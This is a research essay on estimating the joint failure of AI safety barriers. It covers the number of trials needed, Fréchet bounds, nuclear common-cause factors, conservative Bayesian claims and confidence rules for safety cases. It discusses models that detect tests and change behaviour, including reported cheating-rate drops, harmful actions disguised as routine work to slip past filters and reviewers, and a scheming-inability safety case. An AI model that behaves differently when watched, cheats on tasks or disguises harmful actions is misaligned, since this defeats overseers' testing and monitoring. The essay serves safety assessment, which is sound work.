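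Tench and Demeester tested what happens when the expert can't tell direct influences from indirect ones. Their simulated expert said that one variable affects another whenever a chain of arrows connected them. The final graph contained more false arrows than it did with an expert who knew the direct arrows, but the same share of the real ones. This kind of confusion should therefore do little harm in a safety argument.

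### How many trials it takes to find joint failures

The most direct check on a safety case with only a few barriers is to run harmful actions through all of them and count joint failures. Suppose a filter and a reviewer each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will fail about once in 10,000 trials. If dependence makes joint failures ten times as common, 10,000 trials will produce about ten.

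The developer could decide in advance to reject independence after four or more joint failures. If N is the number of joint failures and the expected number is λ, then, to a close approximation,

P(N ≥ 4) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6).

The rule gives a false alarm about 2% of the time when λ = 1 and detects the dependence 99% of the time when λ = 10. Many real failures of independence would be even easier to detect. In the earlier example, where 1% of harmful actions look like routine work and each barrier fails on 90% of those, two barriers would fail together about 81 times in 10,000.

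The filter can process all 10,000 actions automatically, so the reviewer needs to judge only the 100 or so harmful actions that the filter misses, mixed with harmless ones so that the reviewer doesn't know what to expect. If the filter and the reviewer fail independently, the reviewer should approve about one of the missed actions, so about ten approvals would be inconsistent with independence. The developer also needs a separate estimate of how often the reviewer approves harmful actions in general, but the whole test might take a few days.

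Smaller dependencies take far more trials to detect. If joint failures are only twice as common as independence predicts, the rule of four would detect the excess just 14% of the time. Detecting a doubling 99% of the time, with about the same rate of false alarms, takes about 300,000 trials, and detecting a 10% excess takes about 20 million. More reliable barriers also require more trials. If each barrier fails one time in 1,000, even a tenfold excess takes a million trials to detect as reliably.

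The developer may instead want to show directly that the joint failure rate is low, without assuming anything about dependence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, the developer needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5% when p is exactly one in a million, which gives

n ≈ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 million.

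None of those trials can end in a joint failure, because a single joint failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. Even a system that is ten times better than the target has a 26% chance of at least one joint failure in 3 million trials. Butler and Finelli described this obstacle for aircraft software. AI developers can run many more automated tests, but the trials also have to differ from one another. We may learn little more from a million small variations on 50 harmful actions than from the original 50.

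The test actions must also resemble those in use. If the test in the earlier example included no actions that look like routine work, the two barriers would fail together about once in a million trials. The developer would find no joint failures in 10,000 trials and might conclude that they were very rare, even though the rate in use would be nearly one in 100.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers can fix a poor selection of test actions once they notice it. A model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested is harder to deal with. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, acknowledges that models may do this and make evaluation results unreliable. The problem may get worse, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems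 are weakening.

In a causal graph, this adds a variable A, "the model thinks this is a test", with an arrow to T, the model's attempt at a harmful action. If the filter is also a language model, whether it thinks it is in a test may affect F too, and a human reviewer may pay closer attention during a drill. Being in a test could then be a common cause that makes all three barriers work better. If every observation comes from a test that the model recognises, A never changes, so the data can't show a correlation between A and any other variable.

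Suppose that in tests a model attempts a harmful action in one task out of 1,000, and the filter misses 1% of these attempts. Harmful actions then get past the filter once in 100,000 tasks. In real use, the model makes ten times as many attempts and disguises them better, so the filter misses 10%. The rate rises a hundredfold, to one in 1,000 tasks. Running more tests under the original conditions would not reveal this increase, however many were run.

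Researchers can vary what they tell a model, which helps somewhat. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. With the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The study covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

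The effect doesn't always make models look safer than they are. For OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially. The rate moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

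These findings may be compatible, because peralice's added line also gave the model a hint about what the test measured. If so, A should record what the model thinks the test is for. Researchers would find this harder to control than whether the model knows about the test. Either way, a developer can't apply a standard correction to test results, because even the direction of the error may differ between models and tasks.

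Developers don't always report how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic found internal signs that this awareness had shaped something the model did in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Comparing these transcripts with the others wouldn't answer either question, because the situations a model recognises as tests probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

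Data from real use can help fill the gap, and Hsu and Arnesen write that they are starting to track the difference between tests and use directly. This should work well for common behaviour, such as how an agent responds to a warning. It will be less useful for cases where safeguards fail together. These are rare, and they may go unrecorded because an action that gets past both the filter and the reviewer looks like an approved one in the logs.

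## How much to discount a failure probability that rests on independence

When joint failures are too rare or too well hidden to count, a developer has to work out their probability from the separate failure rates. In the three-barrier example, the agent's training, the filter and the reviewer each fail on 1% of harmful actions. If those failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same action is one in a million.

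Without an assumption about dependence, the separate rates say much less about the joint one. The three barriers can't all fail together more often than the best of them fails alone, so the joint probability is at most 1%. It is exactly 1% if they all fail on the same actions, and zero if no action gets past all three. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For events with probabilities a, b and c, they are

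max(0, a + b + c − 2) ≤ P(all three) ≤ min(a, b, c).

Adding more barriers of the same quality doesn't lower the upper bound.

The figure that assumes independence is almost at the bottom of this range. Dependence can lower the joint probability by at most one in a million but raise it by nearly one in 100. So a developer who is unsure about dependence can't expect errors in the two directions to roughly cancel.

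### Weighing the chance that the assumption is wrong

A developer who thinks independence is likely but not certain needs a figure between the two extremes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

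P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. The reader's estimate should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

For the three barriers, let A be the assumption of independence, and suppose there is a 5% chance that the barriers instead fail together completely. Then

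P(all three fail) = 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005.

The total is about 5 in 10,000, some 500 times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so better engineering that cut the independent figure to one in a billion would barely change the total unless it also reduced the second term. The total stays below one in 100,000 only if the chance of complete dependence is under about 0.09%.

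Complete dependence is an extreme alternative to independence, and the result depends heavily on how much dependence is assumed. In the earlier example of harmful actions that look like routine work, all three barriers fail together about 0.73% of the time. A 5% chance of that gives a total of about 3.7 in 10,000, which is nearly as bad as the result with complete dependence. But in the example based on Eckhardt and Lee's model, three programs failed together only once in 10,000. A 5% chance of that would give about 6 in a million, which meets the target of one in 100,000. Experts therefore have to estimate both how likely the barriers are to be dependent and how bad the dependence could be.

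### Whether anyone could establish a figure of 0.09%

No elicitation study comes close to showing that experts are wrong about independence less than 0.09% of the time. To conclude this with 95% confidence, researchers would have to check about 3,300 comparable judgments and find no mistakes. The 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues analysed had only 580 seed questions in total. Even if all 580 had been about independence and the experts had answered every one correctly, the results would rule out only error rates above about 0.5%.

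The record of scientific arguments in general is no more reassuring. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because a serious flaw must also be noticeable to lead to a retraction. Even the low end of the range is above 0.09%.

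High stakes and good physics don't prevent structural mistakes either. Designers expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. A safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory argued that, since cosmic rays had not destroyed the Moon or the stars, similar collisions in the laboratory must be safe. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap: nobody would be alive to notice if such collisions had destroyed their planet. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues fairly count the case as evidence that expert safety arguments contain flaws, but it also shows that the chance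 of disaster given a flaw can be very small.

The developer of the three barriers has an advantage over the physicists, because complete dependence is easy to test. If the reviewer catches a single harmful action that the filter missed, the two don't always fail together. The developer can then rule out complete dependence, which is the worst hypothesis, though milder kinds of dependence remain possible.

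### From guessed to measured common causes in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have been trying to quantify these milder kinds for half a century. The 1975 study of reactor risk for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed for "common mode" failures, but Joel Yellin of the RAND Corporation called the basis for the study's numbers "extremely weak" (quoted in Stott, Britton and colleagues, *Common Cause Failure Modeling*).

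In the same year, Karl Fleming introduced the beta-factor method. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a shared cause that disables every component in the group, and that the rest are independent. If each of m components fails with probability q, then

P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ᵐ.

With q at 1% and β at 0.1, the three barriers fail together with probability

0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001,

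or about one in 1,000. Two barriers would do almost as well, at 1.08 in 1,000, so the third adds very little. Under independence it would have cut the rate a hundredfold.

A beta factor of 5% and a 5% chance of complete dependence give the same probability for a single action, but they describe different risks. Suppose the barriers face 1,000 harmful actions. With a beta factor of 5%, there is about a 39% chance that at least one gets through, and probably no more than two or three will. With a 5% chance of complete dependence, there is a 95% chance that the barriers are independent, in which case almost certainly nothing gets through, and a 5% chance that they are completely dependent, in which case about ten actions do. Testing would soon show whether the barriers are independent or completely dependent, but it can't remove a real beta factor.

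Early values of beta relied heavily on judgment, and some current values still do. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) reports that analysts of Britain's gas-cooled reactors normally set beta by the Unified Partial Method, although interest in more detailed models was growing.

American practice moved towards counting. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, describe how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published guidance on common causes in 1988 and then, in 1998, a database of failures at US plants since 1980. The counts give "alpha factors". For a group of m similar components, αₖ is the share of failure events in which exactly k of them fail:

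αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ),

where nₖ is the number of such events.

In the data for 1980 to 1995, 4.7% of failure events in groups of two components involved both components. Out of 1,000 such events, 953 would involve one component and 47 would involve both, making 1,047 component failures, of which 94 were shared. That gives a beta factor of about 9%, close to the 0.1 used above. The same calculation gives about 3.4% for the 1995 to 2005 data.

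The later data also cover groups of three. Out of 1,000 failure events, about 981 involved one component, 13 involved two and 6 involved all three. That makes about 1,025 component failures, 18 of which (1.8%) happened when the whole group failed. If the three barriers behaved like this equipment, they would all fail on about 1.8 in 10,000 harmful actions. This is much lower than one in 1,000, but still about 180 times the rate if failures were independent.

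There is little reason to think that AI safeguards behave like this equipment. Even within nuclear plants, the rates vary a lot. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that the starting estimates for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water, are two to three times higher than the general ones, while those for pumps and generators are 40% to 70% lower. Stott and colleagues warn against applying nuclear factors to spacecraft, because the factors depend on how the plants test their equipment as well as on the equipment itself. A filter and a human reviewer differ more than two pumps do, which should make them less likely to fail together, but harmful content can be deliberately disguised to get past both, a risk that pumps don't face.

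Counting common-cause events still requires expert judgment. At least two analysts decide whether each event had a common cause, a risk analyst reviews the results, and outside experts check them again. Even so, Ma, Atwood and Schroeder say analysts can interpret the same report differently.

The data are also getting scarcer. The US database has 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for 2017 to 2020, and every component in the group failed completely in just two of those 13. The decline is good for safety, but Ma, Zhang and colleagues think future estimates may need a new method. Digital control systems are a further problem. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor to software, and the Commission has asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether the numbers can be estimated from operating records.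 If an industry with decades of shared failure reports is still working on this, AI developers shouldn't expect a reliable beta factor soon.

### Conservative Bayesian inference and backup claims

A group at City, University of London has developed a method for experts who can state how confident they are in a claim but little else. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, start with an expert who is confident, with probability 1 − x, that a system's failure rate is at most y. Many patterns of belief fit that statement. In the worst one, the rate is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. Therefore

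P(failure on the next demand) ≤ y(1 − x) + x,

where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to work. This is the mixture rule with the chance of failure set to one if the argument is wrong. It is very strict. To claim a failure rate of one in 1,000, the expert needs 99.91% confidence in a rate of one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues say that the bound is too conservative to be useful on its own.

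It improves quickly once the system has worked for a while, because a system that always fails would have failed the first time. After n demands without a failure, the worst remaining possibility is a failure rate z that is high enough to matter but low enough for the system to have survived so far. The bound becomes

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx],

with z chosen to make it as large as possible. For an expert with 99% confidence in a rate of one in 2,000, the bound starts at about 1.05%. It falls to 0.085% after ten successful demands and 0.057% after 50. It never falls below the original claim of 0.05%, unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults at all.

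A backup claim is a weaker claim that should hold even if the main one is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an assessor with 99% confidence in a failure rate of one in a billion. If the assessor is also sure that the rate can't be worse than one in 1,000, the bound on the probability of failure at the next demand is about one in 100,000 instead of one in 100. Proving a failure rate lower than one in a billion, with the same confidence, would make almost no difference at first.

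*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025), a June 2025 talk to a working group on dependable computing, explains why regulators like to see evidence for modest claims even when the developer says it has proved a much stronger one. That evidence would be superfluous only if the strong claim were certain. In Strigini's hypothetical example, 90% of newly certified airliner models crash at most once in ten million flights and the other 10% crash once in 100. A passenger who knows nothing more about a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000, and only evidence about the bad 10% can reduce it much.

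The 1% limit in the three-barrier calculation is a backup claim. It holds however the barriers depend on one another, as long as the developer has measured each barrier's failure rate correctly. Suppose the developer is 95% confident that all three fail together at most once in a million harmful actions. The table shows the bound on the chance that the next harmful action gets through, with and without the backup claim, after a given number of harmful actions with no joint failure.

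| Harmful actions, no joint failure | Without the backup claim | With the backup claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.18% | 0.046% |
| 100 | 0.019% | 0.019% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| 2,100 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

The backup claim makes a hundredfold difference at the start and none after about 100 actions, which fits Strigini's remark that such claims limit the initial risk and then stop helping. About 2,100 actions are enough to bring the failure probability for the next action down to one in 100,000. With no prior belief, it would take about 300,000 actions to show with 95% confidence that the underlying joint failure rate is below one in 100,000. These results measure slightly different things, but most of the saving comes from the developer's initial confidence. A developer who started at 50% instead of 95% would need about 30,000 actions. The method therefore still depends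 on how well experts judge independence, although it makes the effect of poor judgment visible.

The standard calculation needs realistic test actions and a complete record of joint failures. It also makes another structural assumption, that each demand's outcome is independent of the next. Salako and Zhao (2022) derive bounds that allow for doubt about this assumption and apply them to a nuclear plant's protection system. AI developers often change their models, which could make the earlier record irrelevant. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that carry over evidence from before a change, but they assume that the change was an improvement.

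### The objection that no system would pass

One objection to worst-case bounds is that they make every system look unacceptable. Under the Fréchet bounds, a developer could keep adding barriers and never get the failure probability below 1%. Without a backup claim, an airline with 90% confidence in a new aircraft would have to allow for a 10% chance of a crash on its first flight. Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection, that nobody can prove it is safe to drop a pencil. They reply that dropping the pencil seems no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it, so the risks balance out. This reply works for the pencil but not for an AI agent that can delete backups, because it is easy to see how the agent would cause harm.

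A better reply is that developers seldom know nothing about dependence, and even a little knowledge narrows the bounds a great deal. All three barriers can fail together only if the filter and the reviewer do, so a limit on that pair is a limit on all three. If each fails with probability q and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

P(both fail) = q² + ρq(1 − q).

The table gives the resulting upper limit for all three barriers, with no assumption about the model's training.

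| Correlation between filter and reviewer failures | Upper limit for all three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% |
| unknown | 1% |

If the developer can show that this one pair fails independently, the upper limit on how often all three barriers fail together drops a hundredfold. Experts can more realistically give a range for the pair's correlation. A range of 0 to 0.1 implies that all three barriers fail together at most about once in 900 harmful actions. The experts needn't agree on a single value, but they must not understate the upper end of the range, since even a correlation of 0.05 makes joint failures of the pair six times as common as under independence.

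The developer can also find the assumption that affects the result most and work on improving it. With a 5% chance of complete dependence, the total failure probability was 5 in 10,000. Halving either that 5% or the failure rates of all three barriers would halve the total. A few days spent testing the filter and the reviewer together on 10,000 harmful actions could reduce it much more. If only one action got past both, the developer could be 95% confident that their joint failure rate was below about 0.05%. Replacing the 1% in the backup claim with 0.05% lowers the total twentyfold, to about 2.5 in 100,000.

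A few of the systems that still miss their targets will in fact be safe. Delaying a safe system withholds its benefits, but the developer can often reduce this loss by releasing the system gradually. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* credits Strigini and Povyakalo with observing that aviation already works roughly this way. Flight tests provide enough evidence for the first few aircraft to fly for about six months, and their safe operation then justifies flying a larger fleet for the next six. Gradual release suits harms that are limited and easy to notice, but is much less suitable if the first joint failure could be a catastrophe.

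Better estimates of the doubt itself would help most. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have turned out wrong, and by how much. In a talk, Strigini mentions a planned analysis of airworthiness directives, the orders that regulators issue when they find an unsafe condition in an aircraft already in service. A similar record for AI safety cases would let developers replace the 5% in this example with a measured rate.

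## How much confidence a safety case keeps when independence is in doubt

The probability that a system fails is different from the confidence that an argument about it is sound, although people express both as percentages. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can still predict sun and state 95% confidence in the forecast, which describes how reliable the forecasting is rather than the weather itself.

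In a safety case, the forecast is the top claim, such as "deploying this system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". Developers can often be more confident in a weaker claim. For example, they can more easily be confident that the chance of a billion-dollar attack is below a stated figure than that the system poses no cyber risk at all. A decision-maker needs to know both the claimed risk and the confidence in that claim, and can combine them using Ord and colleagues' weighting.

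### How confidence moves up an argument

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and judging safety cases, developed by Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International. It arranges a case as a tree that runs from the top claim down to the evidence. Each step in between supports a parent claim with one or more subclaims, and can also have a sideclaim that states the conditions under which the step holds. If a developer argues that two methods together are stronger than either alone, the sideclaim has to state that they don't share blind spots. The assumption of independence is then an explicit part of the case and needs its own evidence.

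Assessors first check that each claim follows from the ones below it and look for defeaters, doubts that would undermine part of the argument. They estimate confidence numerically only if the case passes both checks.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example about unreachable code, which is code that should never run but might do so after a fault. The subclaim is that tests exercised enough of the program, and the parent claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. The sideclaim is that the testers took their measurements on the code the computer actually executes, not on the source code it was built from. Suppose assessors have 80% confidence in the subclaim and 90% in the sideclaim, and multiply by a further 95% for the inference from one claim to the other. Confidence in the parent claim is then

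0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684.

### Seven components at 99.3% each

Barrett and colleagues applied an earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. The claim is that if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer updates the safety case within five days, and the system goes offline within one more day. Each subclaim has its own evidence and a sideclaim about that evidence. The argument's seventh component is a sideclaim that the three activities follow one another without delay.

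The product rule multiplies the seven confidences together. With made-up values between 60% and 90%, it gives about 17% for the seven-day claim. The sum-of-doubts rule defines doubt as one minus confidence and adds up the doubts. Here they come to more than 100%, so confidence in the claim is zero. For 95% confidence in the claim, with equal confidence p in every component, the two rules require

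p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.27% (product),

p = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 99.29% (sum of doubts).

Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, especially for predictions such as whether executives would take a system offline when doing so costs money. A whole safety case is also much larger than this fragment. If it had 50 components, each would need about 99.9% confidence.

Doubt about independence makes almost no difference to this result. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but the sum of doubts holds without it, because the chance that at least one of the seven components is wrong can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. The product rule gives nearly the same answer. If several components tend to be wrong together, confidence in the claim is higher than the sum of doubts suggests. Dependence lowers confidence when an argument instead relies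 on one piece of evidence to make up for the failure of another.

### A panel made of one language model

Someone still has to estimate how confident to be in each component. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method in which 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played 40 kinds of expert, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies estimated probabilities over up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

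The panel answered 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, and its probabilities were less extreme. The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters from the cyber safety case were to be valid. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance, and gave the eighth, that models scheme and get round fine-tuning, a 19% chance. Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviation of each estimate was 4 to 7 percentage points.

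Barrett and colleagues value this consistency because other people can reproduce the estimates. But the copies can all share a mistake, as in the other single-model panels. Giving more weight to steady answers may also favour copies that ignore good arguments from the others. The panel's forecasts differed most from human forecasts on changing political and organisational situations, and whether a company would shut down its own system is that kind of question.

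A panel that avoids extreme probabilities is also poorly suited to an argument that requires 99.3% confidence in every component. One hundred questions are too few to check that figure, since a panel that was right 99.3% of the time would miss fewer than one of them on average. Barrett and colleagues call the validation preliminary and suggest combining models with human experts.

### Different rules for different arguments

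Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use. Under both rules, each uncertain claim the developer adds lowers confidence, so the top claim of a large case always gets a low figure regardless of the argument, and a thorough case can score worse than a careless one. Their new method is based on how much of the doubt about a parent claim its subclaims remove, which depends on how the subclaims are related.

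- Diverse subclaims address the same doubts by different methods. If the methods fail independently, the assessor multiplies the doubts.
- Partitioned subclaims each cover separate circumstances, such as different hazards. The assessor averages the confidences, weighted by each one's share of the risk.
- A contained subclaim rules out only doubts that another subclaim already rules out. The assessor uses the highest confidence and ignores the rest.
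- Cumulative subclaims build on one another. The assessor multiplies the confidence in each, given that the earlier ones are true.

The table shows what Bloomfield and Rushby's rules give for three subclaims with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| Rule | Assumption | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All three are needed, with any dependence | 55% |
| Product | All three are needed and are independent | 61% |
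| Cumulative | All three are needed, and the second and third rise to 89% and 95% if the earlier ones are true | 76% |
| Partitioned | Separate circumstances with equal risk | 85% |
| Partitioned | Separate circumstances with 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk | 86.5% |
| Contained | The first covers everything the others do | 90% |
| Diverse | Each covers for the others, and they fail independently | 99.7% |

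The remaining doubt ranges from 45% down to 0.3%, a 150-fold difference that comes almost entirely from the assumed relationship between the subclaims.

The seven-day claim is cumulative, because the five days for updating the safety case begin when monitoring detects the attack. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the product rule is exactly right here, since the subclaims assume that the earlier steps succeeded. The low figure for that argument therefore doesn't come from an overly cautious rule.

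The partitioned rule needs more care because whether it applies depends on the parent claim. In one example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from a second and 10% from everything else, and assessors have 90%, 95% and 80% confidence that these are under control. The weighted average, 90.5%, is the right answer if the parent claim is that the system will cope with whichever situation arises. If the claim is that all three are under control, confidence can't be higher than 80%, because the claim is false if any one of them isn't.

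For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. They give an example in which a mistake in a program's specification can mislead both the programmers and the people who decide what counts as a correct test result. An incorrect program then has a 33% chance of passing its tests. If the developer starts testing only after finding good evidence that the specification is testable, that chance falls to 13%. They say they "plucked" these numbers "from the air" to illustrate the method. They also say that no program can derive the network from the safety case, because the case doesn't record these dependencies, so a person has to add them.

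### Doubt about the independence of two methods

Bloomfield and Rushby's main example of diverse subclaims is again about unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence that there is none, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005,

so confidence is 99.5%. They then suppose that assessors have only 90% confidence in the sideclaim that the methods are diverse and independent enough. Multiplying 99.5% by 90% gives about 89.5%, from which they conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low.

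But 89.5% is less than the 95% that testing gives alone, so the developer could raise the figure by deleting the static analysis from the safety case. Multiplying by 90% treats the other 10% as a total loss, as if neither method were evidence of anything once they turned out to be related. In fact the testing would still support the claim. At worst the static analysis would add nothing, leaving the 95% from testing, which is the Fréchet lower bound for the combination. Weighting the two possibilities gives

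0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%.

This calculation weights risks in the same way as an equation in Bloomfield and Rushby's conclusion, though they don't make the calculation themselves. The table compares the two treatments for other levels of confidence in independence.

| Confidence that the methods are independent | Multiplying | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
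| 90% | 89.5% | 99.05% |
| 50% | 49.8% | 97.3% |
| 0% | 0% | 95% |

Multiplying is right when a false sideclaim leaves the parent claim without support. For instance, if the testers measured source code instead of the code that runs, there may be no lower confidence figure to use instead. If the sideclaim is only about independence and either method could support the parent claim alone, weighting is right.

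When a sideclaim contains conditions of both kinds, assessors should separate them. Suppose they are 90% confident that the methods are independent and 98% confident that both were applied to the version of the program the developer will release. If those two conditions are unrelated, confidence in the parent claim is 0.98 × 99.05%, or about 97.1%.

Weighting also assumes that testing still deserves 95% confidence after assessors learn that the methods are related, which may be wrong. If assessors discover that both methods relied on the same incomplete description of the program, they should trust the testing less and fall back on a figure below 95%.

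Even the weighted result leaves a doubt of 0.95%, nearly twice the 0.5% that independence would leave, and more than half of it comes from the 10% chance that the methods are related. Bloomfield and Rushby say the independence assumption has more room to go wrong when confidence in the subclaims is low. With two subclaims at 49%, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. The doubt is still at most about twice what independence implies. That ratio can be much larger when the separate methods are better, so the chance that they are related matters more. With two subclaims at 99%, independence implies a doubt of 0.01%, and the worst case is 1%, a hundred times as much. To claim 99.9% confidence from those two methods, assessors would need to be about 91% sure that they are independent.

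### Whether the numbers deserve trust

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They changed some of the numbers in the inventors' own published examples and often got implausible results.

In one example, the argument that a system is safe depended on a complete list of hazards. Raising confidence in the list from 85% to 99.9% raised confidence in safety only from 89.5% to 90.0%, and cutting confidence in the list to 0.01% still left confidence in safety at 86.4%. In another example, one very weak subclaim among 20 hardly affected the result because the other 19 were strong. A third example began with two subclaims at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims at 95% each raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

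Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results. They treat completeness of the hazard list as a sideclaim and multiply by their confidence in it, so confidence in safety is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%. This is a good answer, and multiplying is appropriate here because handling every listed hazard doesn't establish safety if the list is incomplete.

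They also say that assessors would reject an argument with one very weak subclaim before calculating anything, because assessors must first judge every subclaim to be true. That step would catch a hopeless subclaim but not a doubtful one that assessors accept. If 19 subclaims have 99% confidence and the last has 60%, the average is about 97%, yet a parent claim that needs all 20 deserves at most 60%. They answer the objection about splitting subclaims by saying that a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. That seems right, but the answer works only if assessors lower their figures, which the formula doesn't require.

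The 89.5% in the testing example is the same kind of result as those Graydon and Holloway collected, because adding a second good method lowers confidence. They also found that inventors of these methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of checking them against experiments or historical records. That criticism applies to Bloomfield and Rushby's paper too, since it relies on worked examples. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

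Bloomfield and Rushby present the numbers as a supplement to checking the logic and searching for defeaters. They recommend using the numbers to compare arguments and decide where more work is worthwhile. This is reasonable, because an assessor can learn that an argument depends heavily on independence without believing the final percentage.

### What reviewers have found in real safety cases

Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The first part of the argument is that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic awareness of its situation to cause severe harm. The second is that tests indicate Gemini lacks at least one of these. The first part is a structural assumption because it rules out any route to severe harm that doesn't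 require both.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) found that a single faulty change can cause severe harm without any stealth. Their review took six people about four person-months. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show how likely a model is to do something similar, but they do cast doubt on the claim that severe harm requires stealth.

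The safety case also rests on the premise that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labels the support for this as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. They also found that several steps had no sideclaim and that the stealth tests were less independent than one would expect from their number. They judged that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini does badly on similar tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. They didn't assess confidence in the top claim, because the case still had unresolved defeaters.

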